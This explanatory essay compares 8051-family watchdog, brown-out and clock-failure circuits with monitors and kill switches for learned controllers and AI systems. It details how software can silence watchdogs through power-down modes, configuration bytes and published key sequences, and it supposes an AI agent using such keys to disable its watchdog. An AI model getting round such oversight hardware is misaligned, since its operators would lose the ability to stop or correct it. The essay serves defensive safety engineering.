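# Microcontroller watchdog and reset circuits as a model for fail-safe layers around learned controllers

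## What watchdog and reset circuits do, and why they are compared with AI safeguards

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that resets a processor unless the processor's software restarts the count in time. For example, a small chip might run a motor by repeatedly reading the sensors, setting the motor's power, and updating the display. The motor needs a new command at least every five milliseconds. If the program hangs while waiting for a sensor reading that never comes, the chip's outputs stay as the program last set them, and the motor keeps turning. Later code cannot fix this because the program never reaches it. The program normally restarts the watchdog's five-millisecond countdown on every pass, so when it hangs, the countdown reaches zero and the watchdog resets the chip. On a well-designed board, the reset turns the motor off and restarts the program from the beginning.

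The chip is a microcontroller, a complete small computer with a processor, memory, timers and connections to the outside on one piece of silicon. The program loop is the part of its program that repeats. Its clock is a series of electrical pulses from an oscillator, usually a circuit built around a quartz crystal. The pulses step the processor through its instructions, and without them the processor runs no instructions. Registers are storage cells that each hold one small number. Some of them control hardware directly, so a program can start a timer or change a voltage by writing a number to the right register. An output pin is a metal leg of the chip whose voltage the program sets high or low by writing to a register. That voltage switches the motor through a transistor or relay. A reset forces the processor back to its defined starting state.

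The 8051, which Intel introduced in 1980, is a good chip for studying these circuits because it is small and many other makers have copied and extended it. *The Intel 8051* (James, 2026) lists the original's features as 4 kilobytes of program memory, 128 bytes of working memory, two timers, a serial port and 32 input and output lines. At 12 million clock pulses a second, it ran most instructions in one microsecond, or about 5,000 in five milliseconds. Intel's *Wrinkles and the MCS-51* reports that the company sold 100 million units in the first decade, for products from anti-lock brakes to toys. Atmel, Philips, Siemens, Dallas Semiconductor and other companies made their own versions. *The Chip that Wouldn't Die*, by the chip's architect, John Wharton (1998), cites a market researcher's figure of about two billion units in total by 1998. Today the design survives mostly as a block inside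 larger chips such as USB controllers.

The first 8051 had no watchdog. Intel's *MCS 51 Microcontroller Family User's Manual* (1994) lists the core's features, down to the on-chip oscillator, and does not include one. Later chips in the family had a watchdog, and some also had a brown-out detector.

### The three circuits

Engineers call the restarting of the watchdog's count a refresh, and say that the watchdog trips when the count runs out. On 8051-family chips the refresh is a write to particular registers. The important thing is that the counter is hardware and keeps counting whatever the program does. Clementine, a lunar probe, flew without that protection. In May 1994 its processor apparently hung with one or more thrusters on, and they fired until the fuel was nearly gone, as the engineer Jack Ganssle, in *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, tells it. The designers had worried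 about a stuck thruster and had written a timeout for it, but they wrote it in software, and it hung with everything else. The processor did have a hardware watchdog, which the project had left unused over the lead software designer's objections. (The software team thought afterwards that a simple one might have missed the fault anyway.)

A brown-out detector compares the supply voltage with a threshold and, while the voltage is too low, holds the processor in reset or sends it a warning. Digital circuits need a minimum voltage to distinguish ones from zeros. When a starting motor lowers the supply voltage, or a battery runs low, the processor can misread an instruction and continue from the wrong place, which may be worse than stopping. Powering up carries a similar risk. Intel warns that an 8051 that powers up without a valid reset may start executing instructions from an unpredictable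 location.

The independent oscillator gives the watchdog a clock separate from the processor's. A bad solder joint on the crystal can stop the processor's clock, and a watchdog that counts the same pulses stops too. The program then halts, the watchdog never triggers a reset, and the motor stays on. Ganssle concludes that a really effective watchdog cannot use the processor's clock, which is one reason he distrusts most watchdogs built into the processor chip. On the original 8051, even an external circuit may fail to reset a processor whose clock has stopped, because Intel specifies that the reset pin must stay high for at least 24 clock pulses while the oscillator is running.

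### Safe states, and machines that cannot simply stop

A reset helps only if the starting state is harmless. The 8051's reset sets all its port pins high. If a high pin turns a motor on, every watchdog reset starts the motor, and the board's designer has to wire the driver so that a high pin turns the motor off instead.

A machine is in a safe state when it can do no serious harm, for example with its motor off or its valve closed. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that the vehicle-safety standards define the term inconsistently, and defined it as a state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. They score a system under a given combination of faults, f, as o(f) = 1 if it is safe and still does its job, 0 if it is safe but has stopped doing its job, and −1 otherwise. A fail-safe system scores 0 because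 it stops and goes to a well-defined safe condition. A fail-operational system scores 1 and keeps at least its normal performance. A fail-degraded system also scores 1 but works below normal, like a car engine in limp-home mode.

Their example is electronic steering in which two motors push the same steering rack. If motor A develops a fault, a mechanism cuts its torque to zero. Motor A on its own is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. If B cannot supply even that much, cutting A's torque leaves the car impossible to steer. So looking only at the part that was shut down is not enough to tell whether the shutdown is safe. Some other papers use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps a core function going only until it reaches a safe stop.

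Watchdogs are much better suited to machines that can safely stop than to those that must keep running. Shutting off is normally the right response for a drill or a pump, but not for a pacemaker, where Ganssle suggests that backup hardware might supply a few beats if the processor restarts slowly. An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut off either.

### Why a learned controller is hard to check

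A learned controller gets its behaviour from training, not from hand-written rules. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with hundreds to billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the outputs score well. An engineer can find the line in an ordinary program that switches a motor on, but a network has no such line, and reading its parameters gives very little idea of what it will do with a new input.

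Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, in the context of aviation, that no finite set of tests can certify a neural network over a large input space. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values, and if each can take 256 levels, the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) similarly notes that safety-critical uses of learned controllers in cars, robots and power systems require guarantees that testing alone cannot supply.

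Formal verification tries to get round this by proving a statement about every input in some region at once, which works within limits. An early tool, Reluplex, proved ten properties of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, but according to Christensen and colleagues, the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call the problem open. The networks in their contest ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the tasks were more modest than the upper figure suggests. One image benchmark tests whether changing each pixel value by at most 1/255 can alter the network's answer for a given picture, and its proposers shrank the networks first to make them easier to verify. The benchmark on whether a learned controller keeps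 a simulated quadrotor drone stable uses a network with 275 parameters.

Progress is quick, though. The second-placed tool in that contest was built in two months with an AI coding assistant. Where the network is small and the requirement precise, a proof is better than a monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites an emergency-braking system whose learned controller researchers have already verified. The argument for an outside stop is strongest for large networks and for tasks where nobody can specify correct behaviour exactly.

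Christensen and colleagues have a partial solution. Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft comes in a table too large for onboard memory, and a neural network can serve as a compressed copy. In their better configurations, the network is right for at least 97% of the data. They check every entry in advance and store the ones the network gets wrong in an ordinary lookup table, which the system consults first. The combined system is correct for every entry in the original table. This is a strong example of a non-learned part overruling a learned one, but it depends on having the right answer for every entry beforehand. For vertical manoeuvres, the lookup table also took up more space than the network.

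### The proposal

Most learned controllers have no such answer key. The proposal for them is to add a monitor, a small component outside the network that is not itself learned and can override, halt or reset it. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the reasoning behind designs in which an unverified controller proposes actions, a gate admits, changes or rejects them, and a certified fallback controller takes over after a rejection. The Simplex architecture is the classic example. Because the safety argument is about the gate, engineers can retrain or replace the network without repeating the argument, which is a large advantage when a new version may arrive every few weeks. The paper also warns that nobody had stated precisely when the argument carries over to a new network, and that under a widely used way of certifying such systems it does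 not.

Similar ideas have been proposed for much larger AI systems. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) uses the word "watchdog" for protective hardware on a computer's data bus, out of reach of the main processor and operating system on which a superintelligent AI might run. A forum post, *dead switches as ai safety tools*, comes closest to the original circuit, with a mechanical timer that cuts the power to a cluster of AI processors unless a person resets it. Because the reset comes from a person rather than the watched machine, a trip is evidence about the person and not about the AI. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account. It has no timer and works like an emergency stop button, so somebody has to notice the trouble first.

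### Five properties

Whether any of these AI safeguards deserves the comparison depends on what makes the circuits trustworthy. Ganssle says the best watchdog is external to the processor, shares no resources with it and is "utterly simple". His advice as a whole amounts to five properties: simplicity, separate resources, settings that the watched part cannot change, a defined trigger and a safe action.

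A watchdog can be trusted more than the program it resets because the watchdog is simpler. It consists of a counter and a reset line, so an engineer can work through every state it can enter. A monitor for a self-driving car has to be more complex, because it needs at least an estimate of where the other cars are. The more a monitor has to work out, the more it resembles the kind of program that needs a watchdog.

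For a watchdog, having separate resources mainly means having a separate clock, but a monitor may also need separate sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes how a safety filter that reads the same corrupted camera stream as the planner can fail along with it. A watchdog that shares a crystal with the processor has much the same weakness. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the protected part and its protection.

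A crashed program can write to any register within its reach, including, on some chips, the one that switches the watchdog off. Ganssle advises, "Assume runaway code runs under the guidance of a malevolent deity". This is deliberate paranoia about a crashed 8051 program, which has no aims and can only hit the wrong register by bad luck, but it is closer to the actual worry about a capable AI agent with deep access to its host computer. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues on these grounds for limits in the chip itself, which no software can bypass or modify.

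The comparison is probably weakest at the trigger. A watchdog trips when a count reaches zero and a brown-out detector trips when the voltage falls below a set level, so neither requires judgement. As a result, a watchdog never trips on a program that refreshes it on time while sending the motor nonsensical commands. A learned controller can easily fail this way, by delivering a wrong answer on schedule. Its monitor therefore needs a trigger based on the output or its effects, and somebody has to define "dangerous" as a measurable threshold. Setting that threshold very low would make the machine stop without cause so often that it would be of little use.

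A reset works because many crashes have temporary causes, and the restarted program runs normally. But a network restarted with the same parameters will normally give the same wrong answer to the same input. Halting the network helps if the machine has a safe state to go to. Otherwise something else must take over, which is why *Towards Safe World Models* calls for a backup and a switching condition, not just an alarm. For example, shutting off a drone's motors at a hundred metres is not safe, so the monitor needs a second controller that can land the drone.

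## The watchdog timer in 8051-family chips

The main reason to use a watchdog is that it still works when the software fails. This is only partly true in the 8051 family, where the watchdog's dependence on the software varies a lot from chip to chip. The program has to start the watchdog counter on many of these chips and can stop it again on some.

The original 8051 had no watchdog. Intel's *8051 Architectural Specification and Functional Description* (1980) describes two timers, and the nearest substitute was to set one of them to go off if the main loop ran late. But the timer could only raise an interrupt, which makes the processor break off and run another piece of code. Clearing a single bit disables all interrupts, and a crashed program can do that by accident. A watchdog instead resets the processor, which the program cannot block.

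By 1995 Intel had added a proper watchdog to some members of the family. Intel's *8XC51RA/RB/RC Hardware Description* (1995) describes a design that Atmel later used, down to the register address, in its AT89S52. Microchip, which has since bought Atmel, still lists that chip.

### The Atmel AT89S52

After a reset, the AT89S52's watchdog is off. To start it, the program writes 1EH and then E1H (hexadecimal for 30 and 225) to the WDTRST register. A counter then goes up by one every machine cycle, the processor's basic step, and the program restarts the count by writing the same two values again. If the count reaches 16,383, the watchdog resets the chip. The program cannot read the counter or load a number into it. Only a reset can switch the watchdog off again (Atmel, *8-bit Microcontroller with 8K Bytes In-System Programmable Flash*, 2003).

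The two values are 00011110 and 11100001 in binary, so every bit flips between the first and the second. A data line stuck at 0 or 1 would corrupt one of them, and the refresh would fail.

The watchdog's 14-bit counter trips at 16,383 machine cycles, each of which takes 12 oscillator periods. With a 12 MHz crystal, a machine cycle lasts one microsecond, so the timeout is about 16.4 milliseconds. Changing the timeout requires a different crystal, because the program has no setting for it. At 33 MHz, the chip's maximum clock speed, the timeout is 6.0 milliseconds. The motor in the opening example needs a new command every five milliseconds, so this watchdog is too slow for it at any permitted speed, though it would be fast enough for a heater or a pump.

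Atmel's early *AT89S52-33AC Datasheet* lists a 13-bit counter that trips at 8,191 cycles, which is 8.2 milliseconds at 12 MHz. By November 2003 Atmel had changed the figure to 14 bits, the same as in Intel's design. If all the chips have 14-bit counters, an engineer who trusted the early data sheet would have refreshed the watchdog twice as often as necessary, which does no harm. But the engineer would also have believed that a hung program could leave the motor running for at most 8 milliseconds, when the true figure was 16. Testing with a working program would not reveal this mistake, so someone has to hang the program on purpose and time the reset.

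Atmel is not the only maker with errors of this kind. danielh1 (2011), who used two 8051-family chips from ST, called ST's description of the watchdog "completely misleading" in *beware of the dog*. According to danielh1, writing 0 to the watchdog's register stops the timer altogether, and writing to the power-control register, which has no obvious connection to the watchdog, refreshes it. This is one person's report, but both behaviours would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the timer.

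### Ways round a watchdog that cannot be switched off

Atmel's "no way to disable" is true of the watchdog's own register. A program can still silence the watchdog through other registers.

The simplest way for a crashed program to stop the watchdog is to enter power-down mode, which saves battery by stopping the oscillator. The program enters this mode by setting one bit, so a single accidental write is enough. Atmel points out that the watchdog stops too, because it counts the same oscillator's pulses, and that the chip then waits for an outside signal to wake or reset it. The output pins hold their last values in the meantime, so a motor that was on stays on.

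Idle mode stops the processor but leaves the oscillator running, and Intel's 1995 watchdog kept counting through it. Atmel's does the same by default, but Atmel added a bit, WDIDLE, that pauses the count in idle mode. With this bit set, a device that sleeps most of the time doesn't have to wake up every few milliseconds to refresh the watchdog. But if a crashed program sets WDIDLE and then enters idle mode, both the processor and the watchdog stop until an interrupt wakes the chip.

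When the AT89S52's watchdog trips, it normally also sends a pulse out through the chip's reset pin. The pulse lasts 98 oscillator periods, about 8 microseconds at 12 MHz, and can reset the other chips on the board. Atmel added another bit, DISRTO, that disables this pulse so that only the AT89S52 restarts. If the motor's driver is a separate chip that stores its last command, the processor may then restart cleanly while the driver keeps executing that command.

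The gap between a reset and the restart of the watchdog probably matters more than any of these bits. Every reset switches the watchdog off, including a reset the watchdog causes. Suppose a sensor fails and the program hangs while reading it. The watchdog resets the chip and the program starts again. If the start-up code reads the same sensor before it writes 1EH and E1H, the program hangs again, this time with no watchdog running. Careful programmers therefore start the watchdog among the first instructions. If the program never writes the two values, the chip runs without a watchdog and gives no sign of it, much as the Clementine probe flew with its hardware watchdog unused.

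Other makers chose a safer default. The *83C576 Datasheet* (Philips Semiconductors, 1998) describes an 8051-family chip whose timer is already in watchdog mode after reset, so the program must refresh it from the start.

Atmel's AT89S8253 offers both a weak watchdog and a strong one, and a bit called HWDT selects between them. When HWDT is 0, the program starts and stops the watchdog by setting and clearing another bit. When HWDT is 1, the program starts it with the 1EH and E1H pair, and after that only a reset stops it. Atmel's *AT89S8253-24PC Datasheet* (2010) lists HWDT as 0 after a reset, so the weak version is the default. The timeout is adjustable from 16 milliseconds to about two seconds at 12 MHz, but even the shortest setting is longer than the motor's five milliseconds.

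### The NXP P89LPC9151: wrong writes trip the watchdog

NXP, formerly Philips Semiconductors, used a stricter watchdog in the P89LPC9151 and its two sister chips, which are small, fast versions of the 8051 with 14 or 16 pins. To refresh the watchdog, the program writes A5H to one register and then 5AH to another. According to NXP's *P89LPC9151/9161/9171 User manual* (2010), a wrong sequence resets the chip immediately. Atmel specifies no such reset for the AT89S52, so a program that writes invalid values to the refresh register can keep doing damage until the watchdog times out.

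Between the two writes that refresh the watchdog, the program may read the chip's control registers but may not write to them. If an interrupt arrives between those writes and its code writes to a control register, as most interrupt code does, the watchdog trips even though the program is working correctly. NXP therefore tells programmers to disable interrupts before the refresh and enable them again afterwards.

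The watchdog's settings have the same protection. The program writes the timeout and other options into two registers, WDCON and WDL, but the new values take effect only at the end of a refresh. If the program writes to WDCON and does not refresh the watchdog immediately afterwards, the chip resets. So a crashed program that accidentally writes to the watchdog's settings will usually trigger the reset needed to recover from the crash.

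The timeout is much more flexible than on the AT89S52. A prescaler first divides the clock down, and an 8-bit counter then counts the slower pulses. NXP's formula for the number of clock pulses before a trip is

clocks = 2^(5 + PRE) × (WDL + 1) + 1

where PRE is the prescaler setting, from 0 to 7, and WDL is the counter's starting value, from 0 to 255. The smallest settings give 2^5 × 1 + 1 = 33 clocks. The watchdog's own oscillator runs at 400 kHz, so 33 clocks take 82.5 microseconds. The largest settings give 2^12 × 256 + 1 = 1,048,577 clocks, or 2.62 seconds.

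This range covers the five-millisecond motor, but the oscillator's tolerance limits the setting. At 400 kHz, five milliseconds is 2,000 clocks. With PRE at 0, each step of WDL adds 32 clocks, and the largest setting that fits is WDL = 61, which gives 1,985 clocks, or 4.96 milliseconds. But NXP guarantees the oscillator only to within 5%. If it runs 5% slow, those 1,985 clocks take 5.2 milliseconds, so the engineer has to drop to WDL = 58, or 1,889 clocks. The watchdog then trips at 4.97 milliseconds if the oscillator is 5% slow and at 4.50 if it is 5% fast, so the program has to finish every pass within 4.5 milliseconds to be safe from false trips. This is about a tenth less time than the motor allows, but the watchdog's separate oscillator lets it keep counting if the processor's clock fails.

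### Two bits that take control away from the program

The watchdog can reset the P89LPC9151 only when a bit called WDTE is 1. This bit is in UCFG1, a configuration byte in the chip's flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. When WDTE is 0, the timer runs but cannot reset the chip, and the program can use it as an ordinary timer.

A timeout resets the chip when WDTE is 1. The program can still switch the watchdog to the processor's clock, or stop the timer by clearing a run bit and completing a refresh. Neither is likely to happen by accident, but any program that makes the right writes in the right order can do either.

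A further bit in the same byte, WDSE, removes that control. With both bits at 1, the hardware forces the timer to run and forces it onto its own oscillator, and the program can write the settings only once after each reset. A bad first write could at worst choose the longest timeout, 2.62 seconds. Power-down mode no longer helps a crashed program either, because the watchdog's oscillator keeps running through it, at a cost of about 50 microamps. (One trap remains. UCFG1 also selects the processor's clock, and one of the choices is the watchdog's oscillator. A designer who picks it to save power puts both on the same clock again.)

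A watchdog trip on the P89LPC9151 resets less of the board than one on the AT89S52. The reset pin works only as an input, so the watchdog cannot pass the reset on to other chips. At reset, the port pins become inputs and stop driving anything, whereas the original 8051's pins go high. A resistor on the board therefore has to hold the motor's driver off until the program takes over again.

### Can running code rewrite the configuration byte?

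Much of this protection would be worthless if a running program could clear WDTE. On a chip with factory settings, it can.

NXP's statement that a running program cannot set the features in UCFG1 holds only for the current run, because the chip reads them from flash at power-up. These chips also support in-application programming, which lets a program rewrite the chip's own flash memory, including UCFG1. An earlier manual for related chips, Philips Semiconductors' *P89LPC901/902/903 User's Manual* (2003), lists UCFG1 among the things the user's firmware may access. Philips Semiconductors' *P89LPC906/907/908 User's Manual* (2003) gives the steps for changing such bytes. The program writes the byte's address to one register, the command 6CH to a second and the new value to a third, and the byte changes four milliseconds later.

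The rewrite would probably not affect the running watchdog and would take effect at the next start. This failure is nasty because the watchdog would trip and reset the chip as intended, but the chip would then restart without a watchdog.

The P89LPC9151 has two bits that protect against this. CWP blocks writes to the configuration bytes, but a program can remove that block by sending a clear command followed by the value 96H, so CWP alone prevents only accidental writes. DCCP disables the clear command for the chip's own program. With both bits set, only an external programmer wired to the chip's pins can change UCFG1.

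The strong version of this watchdog needs four bits set to 1: WDTE, WDSE, CWP and DCCP. With all four set, hardly any software fault could defeat it. NXP ships the chip with all four at 0, which leaves the watchdog off and unlocked, so the product's maker has to know about every one of them.

Makers also have good reasons to leave the byte unlocked. In the forum thread *Writing UCFG1 with IAP routines*, an engineer, Mark (2006), was writing a program to update the software of a related chip and wanted it to change UCFG1 first so that stray signals on the reset pin could not interrupt the update. Another engineer replied with the command that clears the protection. With DCCP set, that update would have required opening the product and attaching a programmer. Designers of almost any protective device have to choose between locked settings and remote repair.

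### How unlikely is an accidental shutdown?

Dallas Semiconductor's DS5000 series microcontrollers are 8051-family chips built to keep their programs secret. Their watchdog relies on a key, and the company quantified the key's effectiveness.

The chip accepts writes to certain protected bits only after the program writes AAH and then 55H to a special register, a procedure Dallas called Timed Access. One protected bit refreshes the watchdog and another enables its reset. The watchdog counts machine cycles of the main crystal and trips after 122,800 of them, which is 92 milliseconds at 16 MHz. The program cannot change the count. The shared crystal is more accurate than the cheap oscillators in most separate watchdogs. Analog Devices' *Using the Secure Microcontroller Watchdog Timer* (2001) presents this as an advantage, though watchdogs are usually accurate enough without it.

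Analog Devices puts the chance that an out-of-control chip disables the watchdog by accident at less than 1 in 7.2 × 10^16. The note does not derive the figure, but 7.2 × 10^16 is about 2^56, the number of possible combinations of seven bytes, so it appears to be the chance of producing seven particular bytes at random.

A crashed program may jump to the wrong place in its own code, where the right bytes are already in the right order. The sample program in the same note has a fault routine that contains them. After a watchdog reset, this routine puts a warning on the output pins, uses Timed Access to switch off the watchdog's reset, and enters an endless loop. If a fault made a healthy program jump to that routine, the chip would be stuck in the loop with its watchdog disabled. In a program of 8,000 bytes, a jump to a random address within it has at least a 1 in 8,000 chance of landing where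 the routine will do this, compared with a 1 in 7.2 × 10^16 chance of producing the right bytes at random.

The remedy is to leave such routines out of the finished product, along with any routine that rewrites UCFG1 on the NXP chips. On the AT89S52, no sequence of writes to the watchdog's register will stop the timer, so in this respect the older and simpler design is better than the Dallas one.

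These odds cover only accidents. The values AAH and 55H are in a public document, so an AI agent with write access to the chip could look them up and use them. A setting that no write can change would stop it.

### The Philips 8xC554: a watchdog enabled by a wire

On the 8xC554, the watchdog is on if the board's designer connects the EW pin to ground. The program does not have to start it, and according to Philips Semiconductors' *80C51 8-bit microcontroller*, it is "impossible to disable the watchdog operation by software". NXP's *P87C554SBAA Datasheet* suggests connecting the pin high during development so that the watchdog does not interrupt debugging. Somebody then has to remember to change the connection back, but an inspector can see it on the finished board, unlike a bit in flash memory.

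Philips also prevented programs from stopping the watchdog by entering power-down mode. When EW is low, the power-down bit stays at 0 even if a program tries to set it. The watchdog keeps running in idle mode.

To refresh the watchdog, the program sets an enabling bit, WLE, and then loads a starting value into the watchdog's timer. Loading the timer clears WLE, so a stray write to the timer alone has no effect. The 8-bit timer counts up, so a higher starting value gives a shorter timeout. Each count lasts 6 × 2,048 oscillator periods, or 0.768 milliseconds at 16 MHz, and the 256 possible starting values give timeouts from 0.768 to about 197 milliseconds. A timeout of six counts, or 4.6 milliseconds, would suit the motor. Since the program sets the value at every refresh, a faulty program could lengthen the timeout to at most about 197 milliseconds.

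Philips Semiconductors gives the frequency of the timer's input signal as one sixth of the oscillator's, "0.5 MHz with a 12 MHz oscillator", but one sixth of 12 MHz is 2 MHz. NXP's *P87C554 Datasheet*, for a slower version of the chip, correctly gives one twelfth and 1 MHz. Whoever adapted the text for the faster version seems to have halved the frequency instead of doubling it. The formula and timeouts in the same passage are consistent with 2 MHz, so an engineer who used those would not have been affected by the error.

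Philips compares the circuit to the "dead man's handle" in a locomotive, which stops the train if the driver lets go. It advises programmers to first determine how long the machine can tolerate a malfunctioning processor, which sets the longest acceptable timeout. They should then estimate the worst-case running time of every part of the program, including all branches and interrupts, and place the refreshes so that none can come late. This is harder with a shorter timeout. A designer who instead picks whatever timeout stops the false trips may end up with one that is too long to protect the machine.

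The wired pin does not protect against every failure. The watchdog still counts pulses from the processor's own oscillator, so if the crystal fails, both stop. A faulty program can also prevent a reset by continuing to refresh the timer. When the watchdog does trip, it always resets the 8xC554 through an internal connection, but the pulse it sends out on the reset pin lasts only three machine cycles. Many boards have a capacitor on that pin to produce a clean reset at power-up, and the capacitor can absorb a pulse that short, so other devices may not be reset. NXP's *P87C554 Datasheet* (2002) therefore recommends a different power-up circuit for boards where the watchdog also has to reset other devices.

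The table compares the five designs. The P89LPC9151 appears with WDTE and WDSE both set, and the 8xC554 with its EW pin low.

| Chip | Who starts the timer | Who can stop it | Which clock it uses | What a trip resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmel AT89S52 | The program, by writing 1EH then E1H | Nobody through the watchdog's register, except by a reset. Power-down mode stops it, and so does idle mode with WDIDLE set | The processor's | The chip, and other chips through the reset pin unless DISRTO is set |
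| Atmel AT89S8253 | The program | The program, if HWDT is 0. Only a reset, if HWDT is 1, though idle mode with WDIDLE set pauses it | The processor's | The chip, and other chips through the reset pin unless DISRTO is set |
| Dallas DS5000 series | The program, through Timed Access | The program, through Timed Access | The processor's | The chip |
| NXP P89LPC9151 | The hardware, at every reset | Nobody during a run. The program can disable it for the next start unless CWP and DCCP are set | Its own, at 400 kHz | The chip only |
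| Philips 8xC554 | The board's designer, by wiring a pin | Only someone who changes the wiring | The processor's | The chip, and other chips if no capacitor absorbs the pulse |

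## Separate clocks and supply-voltage monitors

Most watchdogs in the 8051 family count pulses from the processor's own crystal. If the crystal fails, the processor stops and the watchdog's count freezes, perhaps at 9,000 of the 16,383 pulses needed to trigger a reset. The output pins hold their voltages without a clock, so a motor that was on stays on.

The processor and the watchdog usually share a supply voltage as well, so a voltage drop can disrupt both at once. Chip makers sell remedies for the shared clock and the shared supply. Most are cheap, but several are disabled by default.

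### The P89LPC9151's second oscillator

The watchdog on NXP's P89LPC9151 has its own 400 kHz oscillator. The processor can run from a separate 7.373 MHz on-chip oscillator or from an external clock signal supplied through a pin. If the external signal stops, the processor freezes, but the watchdog keeps counting and triggers a reset, which should turn the motor off. The program does not restart, because the chip reads its clock choice from the configuration byte UCFG1 at every reset, and UCFG1 still selects the external signal. This is acceptable if the motor can safely stop.

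The designer can undo the separation by setting UCFG1 to run the processor from the watchdog's oscillator. A running program can do the same by writing to a clock register. That would slow the processor to about an eighteenth of its normal speed, so the program would probably miss its next watchdog refresh. The resulting reset would limit the danger by restoring the clock that UCFG1 selects.

The program can instead run the watchdog from the processor's clock, which allows a timeout closer to the motor's limit. NXP calibrates the processor's 7.373 MHz oscillator to within 1%, but the watchdog's own oscillator only to within 5%. The drawback is that the watchdog then stops whenever the processor's clock does, including in power-down mode.

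A careful program would therefore switch the watchdog back to its own oscillator just before going to sleep. NXP warns that the switching circuit needs a few more pulses from the old clock to complete the change, so the program has to wait four processor clocks after the refresh, about half a microsecond at 7.373 MHz, before it enters power-down. If it doesn't wait, the old clock may stop before the switch is complete. The watchdog then has no clock and stays stopped until the processor's clock starts again.

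Setting both WDTE and WDSE avoids the trap, because the watchdog then never leaves its own oscillator.

### Circuits that detect a stopped clock

The watchdog in Silicon Labs' C8051F300 family, a faster descendant of the 8051, counts the processor's clock divided by 12, so a dead crystal would freeze it. A missing-clock detector covers that case. According to the data sheet, *C8051F300/1/2/3/4/5*, the detector is a one-shot, a timer that the system clock keeps restarting. If the clock stops, the timer runs out after 100 to 500 microseconds and resets the chip. Even the slowest of these detectors is ten times faster than the five-millisecond motor requires.

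After every reset, the C8051F300 runs from its internal oscillator, whatever clock it was using before, so the program restarts even if the crystal is dead. Start-up code can then prevent the program from continuing if it waits for the crystal. Silicon Labs' procedure for returning to the crystal is to start it, wait a millisecond, and then wait for a flag that shows it is running. If the crystal is dead, the flag is never set, and the watchdog, which is on after every reset, resets the chip repeatedly. A program that stops waiting after a fixed time and stays on the internal oscillator could at least report the fault.

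The program turns the missing-clock detector on by writing 1 to a bit in the reset-source register and off by writing 0. No key sequence protects the bit, and the register is easy to misuse even in a healthy program. Writing to the register changes settings, but reading it gives the cause of the last reset. Programmers usually set one bit by reading the whole register, changing that bit and writing everything back, which here copies the reset history into the settings. If the last reset came from the watchdog, the missing-clock bit reads 0 even when the detector is on, and writing that 0 back turns the detector off. Silicon Labs tells programmers to write the complete value every time instead.

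The data sheet for Intel's *8XC51GB* describes an earlier circuit of this kind, an oscillator-fail detector that holds the chip in reset if the oscillator's frequency falls below 20 kHz. The detector is active after every reset, but the program can turn it off by writing E1H and then 1EH to its control register, which are the watchdog's two refresh values in reverse order. Intel had to allow this because power-down mode deliberately stops the oscillator, and an active detector immediately forces the chip out of power-down.

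That side effect is useful against stray writes to the power-down bit. On Atmel's AT89S52, one such write stops the watchdog and leaves the motor on. On the 8XC51GB, the same write would not keep the chip asleep unless the program had first turned off the detector with the two-byte sequence, which a product that never uses power-down can omit.

These detectors can miss a clock that slows down without stopping. Intel guarantees a reset below 20 kHz and no reset above 400 kHz. With a 16 MHz crystal, the 8XC51GB's watchdog trips after 12.28 milliseconds. If the oscillator slowed to just over 400 kHz, the program would run 40 times too slowly and the watchdog would take 491 milliseconds to trip. Because both had slowed by the same factor, every refresh would still arrive before the watchdog tripped. The motor would get a new command every 200 milliseconds instead of every five.

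A watchdog with its own oscillator would trip in this case, since the slowed program would miss a deadline measured in real time. But the second oscillator can also fail, leaving the program to run normally without a working watchdog, and nobody finds out until the program hangs. A clock detector reacts faster and an independent oscillator covers more kinds of fault, so a chip with both would be better protected than a chip with only one.

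### How a circuit detects a brown-out

A brown-out detector is built around a voltage reference and a comparator. The reference produces a voltage that stays nearly constant while the supply changes, and the comparator's output depends on which of its two input voltages is higher. The reference voltage is usually well below the supply, so two resistors, R1 and R2, first divide the supply down to a fixed fraction of itself. The detector trips when this fraction falls below the reference, which happens when the supply falls below

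V_T = V_ref × (R1 + R2) / R2

where V_T is the threshold and V_ref the reference voltage. *External Brown-out Protection for C51 Microcontrollers with Active High Reset Input* (2002), an Atmel application note that Microchip lists for the AT89S8253 and many related chips, shows how to build such a detector from separate parts. The switching voltage of a transistor, about 0.4 volts, serves as a crude reference. With R1 at 10 megohms and R2 at 1.54 megohms, the threshold is 0.4 × 11.54 / 1.54, or 3.0 volts.

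The resistors multiply any error in the reference by about 7.5. A transistor that switched at 0.45 volts would move the threshold to 3.4 volts. According to the note, designers should recalculate the resistors if they change to another type of transistor. Most ready-made detector chips hold the threshold to within 1%.

The reset threshold has to be lower than the lowest voltage a healthy supply delivers, or the board will reset for no reason. It also has to be higher than the lowest voltage at which the processor works reliably, which can leave very little room. For example, a 5-volt supply with a 5% tolerance may deliver as little as 4.75 volts, and the processor might need 4.5. The DS1232, a separate monitoring chip from Dallas Semiconductor, just fits in that range on its tighter setting, where it trips somewhere between 4.50 and 4.74 volts, according to Analog Devices' *Advantages of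 Using a MicroMonitor and a Simple Application Demonstrating the Use*. On the looser setting it trips between 4.25 and 4.49 volts, so this processor could run below its minimum without a reset.

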